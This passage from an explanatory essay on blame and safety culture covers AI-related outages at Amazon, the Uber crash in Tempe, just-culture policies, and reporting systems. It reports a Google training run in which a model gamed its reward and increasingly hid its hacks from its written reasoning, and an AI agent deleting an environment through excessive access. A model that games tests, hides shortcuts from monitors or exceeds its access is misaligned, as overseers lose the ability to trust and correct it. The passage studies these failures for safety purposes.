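- Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Did that make people reluctant to slow down or to question the tools?
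- Did someone delete the reference to AI because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing?

The question about colleagues matters because the engineer's behaviour may have been ordinary. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it.

An AWS spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. A person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but judging whether an agent is more likely to do so requires comparing failure rates with and without AI. If AI is involved in half of a company's changes, it will be involved in about half of the failures even if it has no effect on safety. So neither a list of outages involving AI nor Amazon's reply shows whether AI made outages more common.

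Peer review of access fits the December failure well, because excessive access is the part that Amazon confirms. Senior approval, if Amazon introduced it, fits the March failure less well and would take more work than correcting the wiki. A senior engineer who trusted the same wiki might have approved the same action, and Amazon's security leaders argue that people who approve too much stop paying attention.

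Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. Whether or not the outages prompted this change, it could ease the pressure to use AI, which extra approvals would not do.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of Sepsis Watch, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a common way of misplacing blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

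On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The NTSB found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking while its own system was driving.

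According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that Vasquez failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures to keep them alert, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers seldom looked at recordings that could have shown operators using their phones.

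In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's term only in part. Vasquez could have braked, so she had more control than the term suggests, and Uber's rules forbade her to use her phone. But Uber had given one person the job of watching for something that hardly ever happens, which people do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone down. The criminal case dealt only with her conduct, so a company deciding how to staff its own test cars would learn much more from the NTSB's investigation.

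### When individuals deserve blame

Sometimes a person is to blame, and an investigator who always finds an excuse in the system will miss it. An engineer who fakes a test result to go home early has done something wrong, even if the test is too slow. Colleagues who wait for their tests to finish would be right to resent a manager who ignored the faked result.

Organisations use *just culture* policies to separate such cases from honest errors. A 2014 EU regulation on aviation reporting describes a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In a widely used version proposed by David Marx, an American safety consultant, managers console someone who makes an inadvertent error, coach someone who takes a risk unknowingly or in the belief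 that it is justified, and discipline someone who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

In the payment team, an engineer who hits "approve" by accident would get sympathy, and the team would move the button. One who skips the payment test because everybody does would get coaching, and her manager would need coaching too. One who fakes the test result would face discipline. The amount of harm shouldn't affect the response, though few managers would find it easy to ignore. If two engineers skip the same test for the same reason, a fair policy treats them alike, even if only one of the changes double-charges a thousand customers.

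Reason recommended a *substitution test*, in which the investigator asks whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same in the circumstances. The payment company could run this test as an experiment by giving the harmful change to the other four engineers among their ordinary work, with the same hidden lines and the same queue, on the safe copy of the service. If three of them approved it, punishing the engineer who originally approved it would be unfair and would probably achieve nothing. However, the test would also excuse faking results in a team where everyone does it.

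The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that where the line falls also depends on who draws it. The manager who praises engineers for clearing the queue has an interest in finding that one of them was reckless, so someone outside the team should decide. A fair panel might still have judged Vasquez reckless, and that would not have weakened any of the findings against Uber.

### Encouraging people to report errors

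In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976, partly in response. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, unless the event was an accident or a crime. This gives pilots a personal incentive to report, which is more dependable than relying on their courage.

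A bonus for having few incidents encourages people to hide them. Leveson explains that where employers tried this, groups hid their minor incidents, so nobody investigated them or removed the causes. Suppose the payment team has 20 near misses a month and reports 15. The manager offers a prize for a quiet month, and the team reports only three. The manager's chart shows an 80% improvement, but the team is still having 20 near misses a month. Leveson recommends encouraging reports instead. Some engineers might then report trivia, but the main drawback is the time spent reading it.

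Google saw something similar while training an AI model. Developers score a model's answers during training, and the model can learn to earn a high score through a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the code. This is called *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a reader can sometimes spot the shortcut there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to this written reasoning.

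Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the answers associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger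 or smaller elsewhere.

Google published the figures when it could have quietly corrected the setting, so other developers can check their own training for the same mistake. Publishing was probably easier than after most accidents, because the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Learning from what goes well

Even a perfect reporting system would leave out the ordinary days that NASA's researchers tried to study. In health care, people who apply Safety-II observe everyday work, map how one task affects another, and use meetings that normally review deaths and complications to discuss patients who did well. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) mentions a secretary who used a personal checklist to follow patients' blood-thinning treatment around surgery, although this wasn't part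 of the job. When a plan differed from standard practice, the secretary could phone the doctors to ask whether the difference was intentional. A hospital that replaced the secretary with booking software would lose this check, possibly without knowing it had existed.

Verhagen and colleagues sympathise with Safety-II but find it hard to put into practice. It gives hospitals little guidance on when to standardise work and when to leave people room to adjust. A popular mapping method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), helps analysts describe how variations in different tasks combine, but not decide what to do about them. Its handbook recommends "dampening" variability that gets out of control, but it is unclear how anyone would do that without the rules and barriers of Safety-I. Hospitals that already struggle to investigate all their adverse events can't also study an almost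 unlimited number of ordinary days.

There is little evidence that these programmes improve care. Many researchers have used FRAM, but they often struggle to show that the work they studied got better. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, which is a Safety-I measure, and suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding. Changes in these abilities could be useful early signs, but patients need to know whether fewer of them come to harm. A programme that improved a hospital's score for learning without reducing harm would be hard to justify.

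The best outcome figures come from projects that weren't necessarily designed around Safety-II. One is the Michigan Keystone project, in which intensive-care units used a checklist and a cart of supplies when inserting tubes into patients' large veins. In the 2006 study, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use within 18 months. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the project worked partly because teams adapted the checklist to their own units and nurses gained more authority. That is plausible, but a checklist is also a classic Safety-I tool, so the result doesn't support one view over the other. Infections also fell during a later, similar programme in England, but no faster after staff were trained than before. Some of the improvement in Michigan may also have been part of a wider trend. Whether Safety-II programmes prevent harm is therefore still largely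 untested.

Organizations can start with little extra work by extending investigations already under way. Verhagen and colleagues recommend asking what was ordinary about a case as well as what was unusual. After a double charge, the payment company could examine ten similar changes that caused no trouble, which would take about two hours.

Leveson writes that she can't imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they already know that. But in her own example, investigators had to find out what the nurse normally did with the drug. Her warning that success leads to overconfidence is more convincing, because people who think the risk has fallen may behave in ways that increase it.

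Suppose the payment engineers have skipped the payment test 100 times and no customer has lost money. If each skip had a 3% chance of letting a harmful release through, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 skips. At five skips a month, that risk would mean a harmful release roughly every seven months. The team would learn much more by running the skipped tests afterwards on the safe copy and counting how many fail.
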